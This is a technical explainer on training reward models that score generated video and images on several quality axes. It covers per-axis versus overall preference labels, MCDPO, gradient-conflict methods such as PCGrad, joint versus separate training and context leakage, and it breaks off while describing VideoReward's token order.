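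The distinction matters because a generator can often improve on two independent axes at once. In one of Lee and colleagues' summarisation tests, two reward models ranked 43.8% of pairs the same way, fairly close to chance. Generators trained with different weightings of the two rewards gave only slightly different results, so there was little trade-off between the rewards. However, low correlation does not guarantee that both axes can improve together, because it describes ordinary outputs and training pushes a generator towards unusual ones. Jang and colleagues' own generator, described below, showed a trade-off between aesthetics and CLIP score.

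### What the overall label does to each axis

Suppose a reward model computes a visual score and a text score, and its total is a weighted sum of the two. The training data contain only the overall winner. For clips A and B, let $d_v$ and $d_t$ be the differences between their visual scores and their text scores, A minus B. The model's predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(D)$, where

$$D = w_v d_v + w_t d_t$$

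If the annotator chose A, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(D)$. Gradient descent changes each difference in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k} = w_k\,\big(1 - \sigma(D)\big)$$

This is positive for every axis with a positive weight, so all the differences move towards the overall winner, even on axes where it lost.

In the pair of dog clips from the first section, A is sharper, B follows the prompt better, and the annotator prefers A overall. The model starts with all scores at zero, so $\sigma(D) = 0.5$. Both weights are 0.5, so the push on each difference is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ towards A, which is right for visual quality but wrong for text alignment.

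With a label for each axis, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d_v) - \log\sigma(-d_t)$, because B won on text. The push is now +0.5 on the visual difference and -0.5 on the text difference. The important change is that the text difference now moves towards B. The pushes are also larger, but their size depends on the weights and the learning rate.

A pair that pushes the text score the wrong way does little harm if other pairs correct it. Suppose that the true differences on the two axes are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and that annotators always choose the clip with the higher weighted total. With equal weights, the overall winner also has better text alignment in 75% of pairs, so most pairs push the text score the right way. With weights of 0.1 on text and 0.9 on visuals, this falls to 54%, which leaves very little signal. If the axes are also negatively correlated, it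 can drop below half. With weights of 0.2 on text and 0.8 on visuals and a correlation of -0.5, it is 41%. A text score trained by itself on those overall labels would learn to prefer the clip that follows the prompt less well.

### What overall labels can and cannot recover

Overall labels are still useful despite these wrong pushes. A model trained on enough varied pairs can learn the correct total, and if it already has a reliable measurement of each axis, it can also learn the weight of each axis.

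Suppose a developer has measured visual quality and text alignment separately and wants to know how much people care about each. The measured differences, $x_v$ and $x_t$, are now fixed, and only the weights $\beta_v$ and $\beta_t$ have to be learned:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_v x_v + \beta_t x_t)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. If annotators choose A 95% of the time when it is one point better on both axes, and 73% of the time when it is one point better on visuals but one point worse on text, the log-odds are about 3 and 1. Then $\beta_v + \beta_t = 3$ and $\beta_v - \beta_t = 1$, so the weights are 2 for visuals and 1 for text. Without the conflicting pairs, the developer would know only that the weights add up to 3.

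Learning the axis scores themselves from overall labels is a different matter. Suppose that B scores 0 on both axes and the weights are again 0.5. If A scores 3 on visuals and -1 on text, its total is 1. If it scores 0 on visuals and 2 on text, its total is also 1. In both cases the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, although the first version has A losing on text and the second has it winning. More generally, for any function $h$ of the prompt and the output, the scores

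$$r_v' = r_v + \frac{h}{w_v}, \qquad r_t' = r_t - \frac{h}{w_t}$$

give the same total as $r_v$ and $r_t$. Every overall label fits both versions equally well, so collecting more of them cannot settle which is right. In statistical terms, the separate scores are not identifiable. Hiding the prompt from the visual score would narrow the possibilities, but $h$ could still be any function of the video alone. Separate scores need some information about the separate axes, either from labels or from scorers that already measure them.

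A developer who only wants the total may not need the separate scores. If annotators share one set of priorities, and those are the priorities the generator should follow, an overall label is a perfectly good target. It does tie the model to that trade-off. Someone who later wants more motion and less polish would need new labels, whereas separate scores could be reweighted. (The reverse also holds: axis labels alone don't show how much people care about each axis, which is one reason to collect some overall labels as well.)

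The recovery argument also assumes that the model has the right form, which a fixed weighted sum may not have. Under the annotation guidelines for *ImageReward*, the balance between fidelity and alignment depended on how large the differences were. Priorities can also change from prompt to prompt. Oshima and colleagues compared their metrics with overall ratings from Google's Gemini model. For prompts that call for a lot of action, the amount of motion correlated more strongly with the rating than the consistency metrics did, while consistency and smoothness mattered more for calmer prompts. A model that sees the prompt could learn this, but not if it uses the same weights for every prompt.

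### Annotators with different priorities

If priorities vary between annotators and the labels do not record who made each choice, the model cannot adjust for the variation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that a Bradley-Terry model trained on these pooled labels ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

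The reason can be seen from the loss. Suppose that people compare every pair of outputs equally often, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share who choose $a$ over $b$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, up to scale. The left-hand side rises with $r_a$, so the output with the highest Borda count gets the highest score.

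This ranking can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose we add a third dog clip, C, which has the same movement as B but worse flicker. 60% of annotators care mostly about a clean picture and rank the clips A, B, C. The other 40% care mostly about movement and rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the other clips, so its average is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts B first. Solving the equations gives A about a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of annotators chose A over B.

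Removing C from the dataset would put A back on top. The model's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other clips people happened to compare, and the pooled labels don't show that two groups disagreed. Labels for each axis would avoid this particular problem, because both groups can agree that A is cleaner and B moves more, and differ only in how much they care about each quality.

### Telling the generator which axes won

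Jang and colleagues tried to make use of conflicting pairs when training an image generator. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each image an implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the image's probability under the generator being trained to its probability under the original generator. The Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap in implicit reward between the winning and the losing image. Because the usual label covers the whole image, a conflicting pair also trains the generator to reproduce the winner's weaknesses.

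There are several ways to keep more of the information. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave a language model a separate output head and a separate DPO loss for each objective. Jang and colleagues' method, MCDPO, keeps a single output but adds an input, a vector $\gamma$ that records whether the first image won (1), tied (0) or lost (-1) on each axis. The target is

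$$P(A \succ B \mid \gamma) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\gamma_k\,\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big)\Big)$$

For the pair of dog clips, $\gamma$ is (1, -1). If the visual and text differences start at zero and each has a weight of 0.5, the pushes on them are now +0.25 and -0.25, both in the right direction.

In practice, the generator receives the vector as words, such as "win tie", rather than computing a separate $r_k$ for each axis. Extra layers process these words together with the prompt and the unfinished image. A short first stage trains only these layers. In the main stage, each pair appears twice, once for each image, with the signs reversed the second time. The human choice is one entry in the vector, alongside the results from the four scoring models. To produce an image, the developer sets every axis to "win" and steers the generator away from what it would produce for "lose".

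The paper argues that the best solution to this loss splits into one reward per axis, but this does not quite follow. Once the vector is given, the first image is always preferred, so the labels have no randomness from which to estimate the weights. Any score that rises with the axes the image won and falls with those it lost would fit, so the case for MCDPO rests on its experiments.

#### Reward dropout

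When one loss combines several axes, an easy axis can keep the generator from learning a difficult one. Once the generator confidently separates two images on aesthetics, $\sigma$ approaches 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, even if the generator has learned nothing about the match with the prompt. MCDPO counters this by randomly replacing entries of the vector with ties, which removes those axes from the example. The replacement rate is 15% for CLIP, 20% for each of the other three scoring models and zero for the human choice.

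Without dropout, the trained generator's images beat the original generator's on aesthetic score for 96.0% of prompts, but on CLIP score for only 49.2%. With dropout, the figures were 91.8% and 57.6%. The CLIP win rate was still 57.3% when the researchers turned off dropout for CLIP alone, so the improvement did not depend on dropping CLIP itself. The benefit seems to come from hiding the easier axes often enough for the generator to learn the harder one.

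#### Results

The main comparison used each method to train the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same amount of data, 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the trained generator's image scored higher than the original generator's. A figure of 50 means no improvement.

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
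| DPO, random pairs | 75.1 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 86.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81.4 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs | 85.2 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| Conditional DPO, human label only | 79.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 73.5 |

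(The paper gives MCDPO's average as 81.1, but its six win rates average 81.4.)

The first four metrics are the same models that supplied MCDPO's axis labels, so high scores on them mainly show that MCDPO fit its training labels. On the two held-out metrics, ImageReward and MPS, MCDPO beat ordinary DPO by 20.3 and 8.6 points. It beat DPO trained on conflict-free pairs by only 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS, and MCDPO was 5.2 points worse on CLIP. Discarding conflicting pairs therefore achieved most of the improvement, though it required starting from a dataset more than five times as large.

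The last row helps show where the rest came from. That generator had the same added layers and steering as MCDPO, but only the human label. It averaged 73.5, almost halfway from ordinary DPO to MCDPO. Adding the four axis labels raised ImageReward by 7.0 points and MPS by 3.5, and brought CLIP back from 46.8 to 57.6. Steering strength also matters. In a separate test with a slightly different steering formula, MCDPO averaged 74.5 at a strength of 1 and 79.8 at 7.5.

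On conflicting pairs alone, the gap between the two methods is large, at 59.0 against 77.0 on average and 12 to 17 points on the held-out metrics. This supports the view that such pairs contain useful information. However, the comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because it learned only from the human choice, which in these pairs contradicts at least one of the scoring models, unless the models contradict one another. DPO's poor results on those models' metrics are therefore partly due to how the pairs were selected.

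The same caution applies to another test, on pairs where the option people chose had the lower aesthetic score. The implicit reward of ordinary DPO agreed with the aesthetic score on 35% of these pairs, or 30% after training on conflicting pairs only. It therefore agreed with the human choice on 65% and 70% of them. Jang and colleagues describe the low agreement with the aesthetic score as damage to the aesthetic axis, but a single score can't match both labels on these pairs, and DPO was trained to match the human choice.

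Other results favour MCDPO. Human evaluators ranked images from five generators for 100 prompts. MCDPO's images had an average rank of 2.14, compared with 2.90 for the next best generator, which was trained with another preference method, DSPO. The five did not include a generator trained with DPO on conflict-free pairs. On the larger generator SDXL, MCDPO used only 3% of the dataset and still beat a released DPO model trained on all of it, by 77.7 to 68.6 on ImageReward and 64.3 to 60.4 on MPS. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels on each axis hardly changed MCDPO's average. Training separate generators for each axis and averaging their parameters worked much less well. The merged conditional models averaged 63.1, with a CLIP win rate of 32.3.

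Because the vector is an input, the developer can change the request without retraining. Asking for a win on aesthetics alone raised the aesthetic win rate to 95.8 but lowered CLIP to 49.3, while asking for a win on CLIP alone gave a CLIP win rate of 59.0. This trade-off was not apparent from the near-zero correlation in the training data. The researchers reduced it a little by changing the request partway through generation. An image's overall structure forms early and its fine detail later, so they asked for a tie on aesthetics during the first 25 steps and a win during the last 25. CLIP rose to 59.6, still below the 60.4 that ordinary DPO reached, while the average stayed about the same.

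MCDPO trains a generator, and its implicit reward would make a weak reward model. That reward picked the winner in 58.7% of pairs for the human choice, 66.2% for aesthetics and 59.4% for CLIP, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are therefore better evidence of the value of axis labels for conflicting pairs than of how well a network can score each axis.

### Training on one kind of pair

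Tsoi and Dönmez came closer to that question by training reward models separately on pairs where two quality axes conflicted and pairs where they agreed. They used a variant of DPO in which helpfulness pairs train the language model directly and a reward model for a second axis adjusts the loss. They left the helpfulness pairs unchanged and retrained only the reward model on each set. They then scored the resulting language models' responses, not the reward models.

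For UltraFeedback, the second axis was instruction-following. With most of the weight on that axis, the reward model trained on conflicting pairs led to better instruction-following than the one trained on conflict-free pairs (0.511 against 0.475) but lower helpfulness (0.412 against 0.451). These scores may mostly reflect length and repetition rather than a trade-off between the two axes, because the responses from the conflicting-pair run averaged 212 words instead of 676 and were much less repetitive.

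The HelpSteer experiment used verbosity, with the reward reversed so that the language model would learn to be brief. These are the results with 90% of the weight on brevity:

| Verbosity model trained on | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage (starting model) | 0.621 | 0.420 |
| All pairs | 0.609 | 0.317 |
| Conflict-free pairs | 0.581 | 0.305 |
| Conflicting pairs | 0.691 | 0.419 |

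With conflicting pairs, trying to reduce verbosity left the verbosity score unchanged and raised helpfulness instead. This may be because the more verbose response in these pairs is always the less helpful one. A reward model trained on them can therefore get every verbosity label right by learning to recognise unhelpful responses, and steering away from its high scores then makes responses more helpful. In the conflict-free pairs, the more verbose response is always the more helpful one, so steering away from verbosity should reduce helpfulness somewhat, as it did here.

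The evidence for this explanation is thin. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two sets of pairs differ in size and content, so Tsoi and Dönmez call the comparison descriptive rather than causal. When they kept only the shorter training examples, the number of conflicting pairs fell from about 3,500 to about 900, and the language model trained with those examples became far more verbose (0.653) and slightly less helpful (0.585) than the starting model.

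Regardless of these results, if a developer keeps only the pairs on which two axes agree, the two axes will have identical labels. If a visual-quality head and a text-alignment head were trained on those pairs, nothing in the data would stop them from learning the same score.

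## Training all axes in one shared network

When each axis has its own labels, it can have its own loss. In a shared network, all of these losses update the same backbone, so training on one axis can improve or worsen the scores on another.

### Adding up the gradients

The gradient of a loss gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. When the total loss is the sum of the losses for each axis, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. For any one parameter, gradients with the same sign reinforce each other, and gradients with opposite signs partly cancel. If one axis's gradient is much larger than the rest, it largely determines the step.

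Suppose a backbone has only two shared parameters. The gradient for visual quality is $g_v = (1, 0)$ and the gradient for text alignment is $g_t = (-0.5, 1)$, so their sum is $(0.5, 1)$. A small step of gradient descent on the summed loss lowers each axis's loss by the step size times the dot product of that axis's gradient with the sum. Both losses still fall, but more slowly than if each axis were trained alone. The visual loss falls by 0.5 times the step size instead of 1, and the text loss by 0.75 instead of 1.25.

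If the text gradient is three times as large, the sum becomes $(-0.5, 3)$. By the same calculation, the visual loss rises by 0.5 while the text loss falls by 9.75, so the total loss goes down even though visual quality gets worse.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, as in the first example, where it is -0.45. They point out that conflict alone isn't harmful, because a small enough step using the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. In their view, conflict does harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and a sharply curved loss. A step of realistic size then lowers the dominant task's loss less than its gradient predicts, and raises the other task's loss more.

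In a reward model, conflict depends on the model's errors and on how the heads use the shared features. Let $h$ be the features of a clip, $w_k$ the weights of the head for axis $k$, and $e_k$ the score minus the rating. With squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $2 e_k w_k$, so for two axes the dot product is

$$4\, e_j e_k\, (w_j \cdot w_k)$$

Take clip B, in which the dog runs but its coat flickers. Suppose that the model scores its visual quality too high and its text alignment too low. If both heads put positive weight on the same features, the gradients conflict. If the heads use different features, the product is zero. If both scores are too low, heads that share features produce gradients that agree, even though annotators gave the clip opposite verdicts on the two axes. (Gradients can also conflict in earlier layers, where one parameter affects many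 features.)

Separate losses do prevent an axis that the model has already learned from shrinking the gradient for a harder one, which is the problem MCDPO's reward dropout was meant to address.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, alters conflicting gradients before adding them. From each gradient it subtracts the part that points against the other:

$$g_v' = g_v - \frac{g_v \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}\, g_t = (1, 0) + 0.4\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)$$

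$$g_t' = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot g_v}{\lVert g_v \rVert^2}\, g_v = (-0.5, 1) + 0.5\,(1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

The new sum is $(0.8, 1.4)$. The visual loss now falls by 0.8 and the text loss by 1.0, both more than with the plain sum. Part of the improvement comes from a longer step, since the new sum has a length of 1.61 instead of 1.12. Scaled to the plain sum's length, the new sum would reduce the losses by 0.55 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 and 0.75 for the plain sum, so PCGrad mainly shifts progress from text alignment to visual quality. The benefit is clearer when one gradient dominates. With the tripled text gradient, PCGrad's sum is $(0.8, 3.4)$, and the visual loss falls by 0.8 instead of rising.

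With two axes, a small enough PCGrad step never raises either loss. With three or more, removing a conflict with one axis can bring back a conflict with another. The result therefore depends on the order of the subtractions, which PCGrad picks at random each time. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that the importance of this random order suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. It also objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. Yu and colleagues' main convergence theorem covers two tasks with convex losses. It doesn't rule out training stalling where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, although they expect the noise in small batches to prevent this.

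The practical obstacle to using PCGrad is memory, because it needs a separate gradient for each axis, while ordinary training computes only one for the total loss. For a model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one gradient takes up 16 GB and gradients for five axes take up 80 GB.

### Changing the weights instead

A cheaper approach is to adjust the weights $\lambda_k$ in the total loss during training. Uncertainty weighting, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed in 2018, learns a noise level $\sigma_k$ for each axis along with the network:

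$$L = \sum_k \left( \frac{L_k}{2\sigma_k^2} + \log \sigma_k \right)$$

A larger $\sigma_k$ reduces the weight of that axis, and the logarithm keeps training from reducing every axis's weight to almost nothing by making all the noise levels huge. For a given loss, the best choice is $\sigma_k^2 = L_k$, which gives the axis a weight of $1/(2L_k)$. If the losses on two axes are 0.2 and 0.8, their weights become 2.5 and 0.625. The method therefore treats a high loss as a sign of noisy labels, so an axis that is merely difficult gets less weight when it may need more.

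Random loss weighting draws new weights at every training step, for example from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. Text alignment might get 40% of the weight in one step and 5% in the next. Over many steps, each axis gets the same average weight, so the method amounts to equal weighting with added noise. It was proposed as a litmus test for more elaborate schemes, which should at least be able to beat it.

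Wang and colleagues tested both methods on VideoScore's architecture. They fine-tuned the whole network for one epoch on about 36,900 videos that people had rated on five axes. The table shows the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings on the test set, multiplied by 100.

| Axis | Equal weights | Uncertainty weighting | Random weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 81.16 | 81.47 | 82.05 |
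| Temporal consistency | 73.55 | 74.15 | 73.63 |
| Dynamic degree | 57.08 | 56.70 | 56.80 |
| Text alignment | 50.61 | 49.60 | 48.80 |
| Factual consistency | 78.91 | 79.15 | 78.58 |
| **Average** | **68.26** | **68.21** | **67.97** |

Neither uncertainty weighting nor random weighting improved the average. Uncertainty weighting slightly raised scores on the three axes the model already predicted best and lowered them on the two it predicted worst, which would make sense if the weakest axes also had the highest losses. But most of these differences are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues' repeat runs had standard deviations such as 0.43 for text alignment and 0.61 for dynamic degree. Only the 1.81 drop in text alignment under random weighting is clearly larger than this variation.

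The comparison leaves out PCGrad because the separate gradients did not fit in GPU memory. It also leaves out fixed but unequal weights. Wang and colleagues got better results by pruning or reweighting individual training examples, but these methods address bad labels rather than the balance between axes.

### An older debate

These results fit a wider dispute about training one network on several tasks. Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning. Two 2022 papers challenged such claims.

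Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several similar methods with a plain, equally weighted sum of the losses. They gave every method the same training setup, including standard protections against overfitting such as dropout. They chose models on validation data and reported test results, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum in their tests, which included a two-task image benchmark, CelebA (40 labels per face) and reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods partly work by reducing overfitting, which simpler techniques can also do. If so, they may be of little use for a reward model trained on each example only once, as Wang and colleagues' was.

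In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision tasks. They found that specialised methods did no better than ordinary optimisation could. According to Kurin and colleagues, the ordinary alternative was a weighted sum with well-chosen weights.

Neither paper studied reward models, but their results and VideoScore's suggest tuning the fixed weights $\lambda_k$ before trying anything more complicated. This is practical at VideoScore's scale. Wang and colleagues report 16 GPU-hours for training, so trying 20 sets of weights would take about 320. But if the backbone cannot predict two axes well at once, the weights only determine which one it predicts less accurately.

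### Sharing less of the network

A developer can also prevent gradient conflict by changing which parts of the network the axes share. Some of the main options also prevent the labels for one axis from improving predictions on the others.

| Design | Can training on one axis harm another? | Can one axis learn from another's labels? | Backbones to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | No | No | One per axis |
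| Frozen backbone, separate heads | No | No | One |
| Separate models, merged afterwards | Not during training, but merging can | Not during training | One |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | One |

For its language model Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta reasoned that the two qualities sometimes trade off, so a single model might struggle to score both well. Dai and colleagues did the same for *Safe RLHF*. Using separate models only prevents the axes from interacting inside the network. If a halo effect has made the labels for two axes alike, the two models will still learn similar scores.

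If the backbone is frozen and each axis has its own head, the losses share no trainable parameters, so training on their sum is equivalent to training each head separately. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to score peer reviewers' questions about research papers for effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. A frozen language model with 20 billion parameters processes the paper and the question, and each axis has a small transformer as its head. Training took less than 30 minutes on one GPU.

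Average accuracy was 72% with a frozen backbone and 73% with a trainable one. The type of head mattered more, as a simpler head reduced these figures to 65% and 67%. This suggests that the pretrained features already contained most of the useful information, although the heads needed some capacity to extract it. Sharma and colleagues had only 572 annotated questions, so a difference of one point represents at most six questions per axis. A trainable backbone might also benefit more from a dataset as large as VideoReward's. Freezing is riskier if the pretrained features lack information relevant to an axis, such as flicker, because no head can recover it.

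**Merging.** Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained three reward models for Chinese legal writing from the same starting network. One judges style, one judges whether the answer covers the relevant legal elements, and one judges the chain of reasoning. Each learned with a Bradley-Terry loss from pairs that automated rubrics had ranked. To merge them, Cai and colleagues took the change that training had made to each model's parameters and added all three changes to the original network:

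$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

The changes were almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03 in absolute value, which might suggest that they would combine without interfering. The table shows how the merged model performed. The style score is the model's accuracy at telling a reference text from a generated one. The scores for the other two axes measure the quality of the answer it picked from five candidates.

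| Axis | Random choice | Separate model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 |
| Elements | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 |
| Reasoning chain | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 |

Merging preserved 97% of the separate model's advantage over random choice on legal elements, 62% on style and only 28% on reasoning. Parameter changes that barely overlap can still affect the same outputs, since each layer works on what earlier layers produce. Low cosine similarity therefore does not guarantee that separately trained models will merge well.

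The next section covers designs between these extremes, which share most of the backbone but give each axis its own input tokens or specialised layers.

### When one signal helps another

The main argument for joint training is that the backbone can learn the same useful features from different labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their method, SMORM, puts an overall preference head and several attribute heads on one backbone. The total loss is the sum of a Bradley-Terry loss for the overall score and the squared errors of the attribute scores. The two terms can use different datasets, which helps because overall preferences are much easier to collect than careful attribute ratings. A developer may have hundreds of thousands of overall preferences but only 20,000 attribute ratings.

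#### The theoretical argument

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems. The first says that once both kinds of head have fully converged, the average attribute score $\bar r$ has a lower bound that rises with the overall score $r_0$:

$$\bar r(x, y) \ge c\, r_0(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the attributes, taken together, are positively correlated with overall preference. It splits the attribute heads into a part that points in the same direction as the overall head, which produces $c$, and a remainder, which produces $\varepsilon$. If the remainder is large, the bound is weak. The bound also applies only to the average, so one attribute, such as dynamic degree in a video model, could fall as the overall score rises if the others make up for it. The proof also takes the shared features as given, so it does not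 show that training the heads jointly improves those features.

According to the second theorem, joint training with enough data gives both kinds of head a lower squared error than training either alone, because each extra set of labels adds information about the shared parameters.

A toy example shows why this is plausible. Suppose text labels measure a single shared parameter $\theta$ and motion labels measure $-\theta$, both with independent noise of variance 1. Either set alone gives an estimate of $\theta$ with variance 1, and both together give one with variance 0.5. The opposite signs do no harm because each head can apply its own sign. The published proof assumes a positive correlation between the heads, but the extra information enters as a sum of squares, so a negative correlation would add just as much.

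The theorem depends on the assumption that one set of backbone parameters is best for every axis. This can fail when the backbone is too small to represent all the axes well. Suppose the text loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and the motion loss at $\theta = -1$. If the two losses are equally steep parabolas, joint training settles at $\theta = 0$, which is worse for both axes than separate training. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, so it explains how labels for one axis can help the model learn another, but it doesn't show that the axes won't interfere.

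#### The benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared joint training with training each kind of head alone. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses and guessing scores about 50. For the attribute heads, the model picks the response with the higher average attribute score. The attribute ratings came from UltraFeedback in the runs with 400,000 preference pairs and from HelpSteer2 in the runs with 40,000.

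| Base model and preference pairs | Overall head alone | Overall head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped both kinds of head in every setting. The overall head gained more when it had fewer preference pairs of its own, as one would expect if the attribute ratings were filling gaps in the preference data. The attribute heads gained 4.4 to 13.9 points, though two of their starting scores were not far above chance. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, however, the attribute heads got worse in two of the four settings, falling from 50.0 to 48.3 and from 65.1 to 61.0.

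Part of the improvement could come from more data, since the joint model trains on both datasets. In a smaller experiment that helps separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues derived the overall preferences from the attribute ratings, so the joint model had no new human judgements. The attribute heads still improved by 5.5 points with *HelpSteer2* and 6.3 with UltraFeedback, although both started at about 50. Adding a pairwise loss therefore seems to help even without new labels.

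Joint training also produced a more reliable reward. In one test, Zhang and colleagues generated up to 405 responses per prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and checked its quality with a larger reward model. SMORM did better than both an overall model alone and a combination of separately trained overall and attribute models. The combination did worse than the overall model alone because its attribute scores were weak.

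The main limitation for a multi-axis reward model is that these benchmarks test whether the average attribute score predicts an overall choice, not whether, for example, the coherence score measures coherence. Training the backbone on overall preference could raise the benchmark result even if it made every attribute score more like a general impression of quality. The gains are good evidence that attribute ratings help predict overall preference, but weaker evidence that joint training makes the score on each axis more accurate.

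### A measured case of interference

The clearest measurement of interference comes from training a video generator, not a reward model. In *G3-LoRA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) took 17 quality dimensions from the benchmark VBench 2.0, such as camera motion, human anatomy and the effects of heat on materials. For each dimension, the generator produced videos from suitable prompts, and a vision-language model scored them. They then trained the generator on its own videos, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Training changed only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter.

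Training one adapter on all 17 categories reduced the average benchmark score of the generator CogVideoX-2B from 39.87 to 27.95. Human anatomy and identity improved, but human interaction and the order of movements got much worse. Song and colleagues then sorted the categories into groups with compatible gradients, trained an adapter for each group and merged the adapters. The merged adapter scored 40.99, only 1.12 points above the original generator, so most of its advantage over the single adapter came from avoiding the damage. Merging averages the groups' changes, which may also keep the generator closer to its starting point and could explain part of that advantage.

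On a second generator, Wan2.1, joint training hardly changed the average (from 47.07 to 46.99), but camera motion rose by 8 points and human interaction fell by 8. The grouped version averaged 48.18, although the 95% interval for its gain over the original generator just includes zero. Two random groupings did worse than joint training, at 46.38 and 45.82, so dividing the data is not enough by itself.

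The gradients on Wan2.1 also show that conflicts are easy to miss. The gradients of all 136 pairs of categories had positive cosine similarity, so PCGrad would have left them unchanged. Song and colleagues suspected that a change useful to every category, such as adapting to the video resolution, was hiding the differences. They estimated this shared direction from a mixed batch and removed it from each category's gradient, after which 75 pairs (55%) had negative similarity.

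That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because many negative pairs are almost inevitable if the shared direction is close to the average gradient. The remainders must then roughly cancel out across the categories. The individual values are more informative. Heat effects had a similarity of 0.841 with changes of material but -0.818 with keeping a person's clothes consistent. The similarities also correlated weakly with how a training step on one category changed the loss on another (correlation 0.256, p = 0.003).

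These results do not carry over directly to reward models. A generator expresses everything it has learned through one output, so training for visible change can directly undermine training for stability. A reward model has a separate output for each axis, so its axes compete only for the shared features, which probably makes interference milder. Measuring that interference would require comparing a joint model with single-axis models trained on the same labels, which Wang and colleagues did not do in their test of VideoScore.

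## Keeping the axes apart inside the network

Even when each axis has its own labels and loss, its score can still depend on more than that axis, largely because of the features used to compute it. VideoScore computes all five of its scores from the same features, which mix the video with the prompt.

### Context leakage

A language-model backbone receives the video and the text as a sequence of tokens, such as a patch of the video or part of a word. Reward models often attach the head to the last token, because only that token can draw on the whole sequence. A text-alignment score needs the whole sequence, but a visual-quality score should depend only on the video. Liu and colleagues use the term context leakage for cases where the same video gets a different visual-quality score when it comes with a different prompt.

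A visual-quality head can easily learn to reward text alignment too. Suppose the features include a clip's sharpness, $s$, and its match with the prompt, $m$. The two will often be correlated in the training data, because better generators tend to do better at both. The head can then lower its loss by using $m$ as a second clue to visual quality, for example with $r_v = 0.8s + 0.2m$. If someone pairs a clip of a running dog with the prompt "a cat sleeps on a sofa", $m$ might fall from 1 to -1. The visual score would then drop by 0.4, although the clip is the same. A developer who later adds the visual and text scores together would count text alignment twice.

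### VideoReward's token order

VideoReward gives each axis its own token and hides the prompt from the two axes that don't need it. The input has this order:

1. the video and some general instructions
2. the criteria for visual quality, then the visual-quality token
3. the criteria for motion quality, then the motion-quality token
4. the criteria for text alignment, the prompt, and finally the text-alignment token

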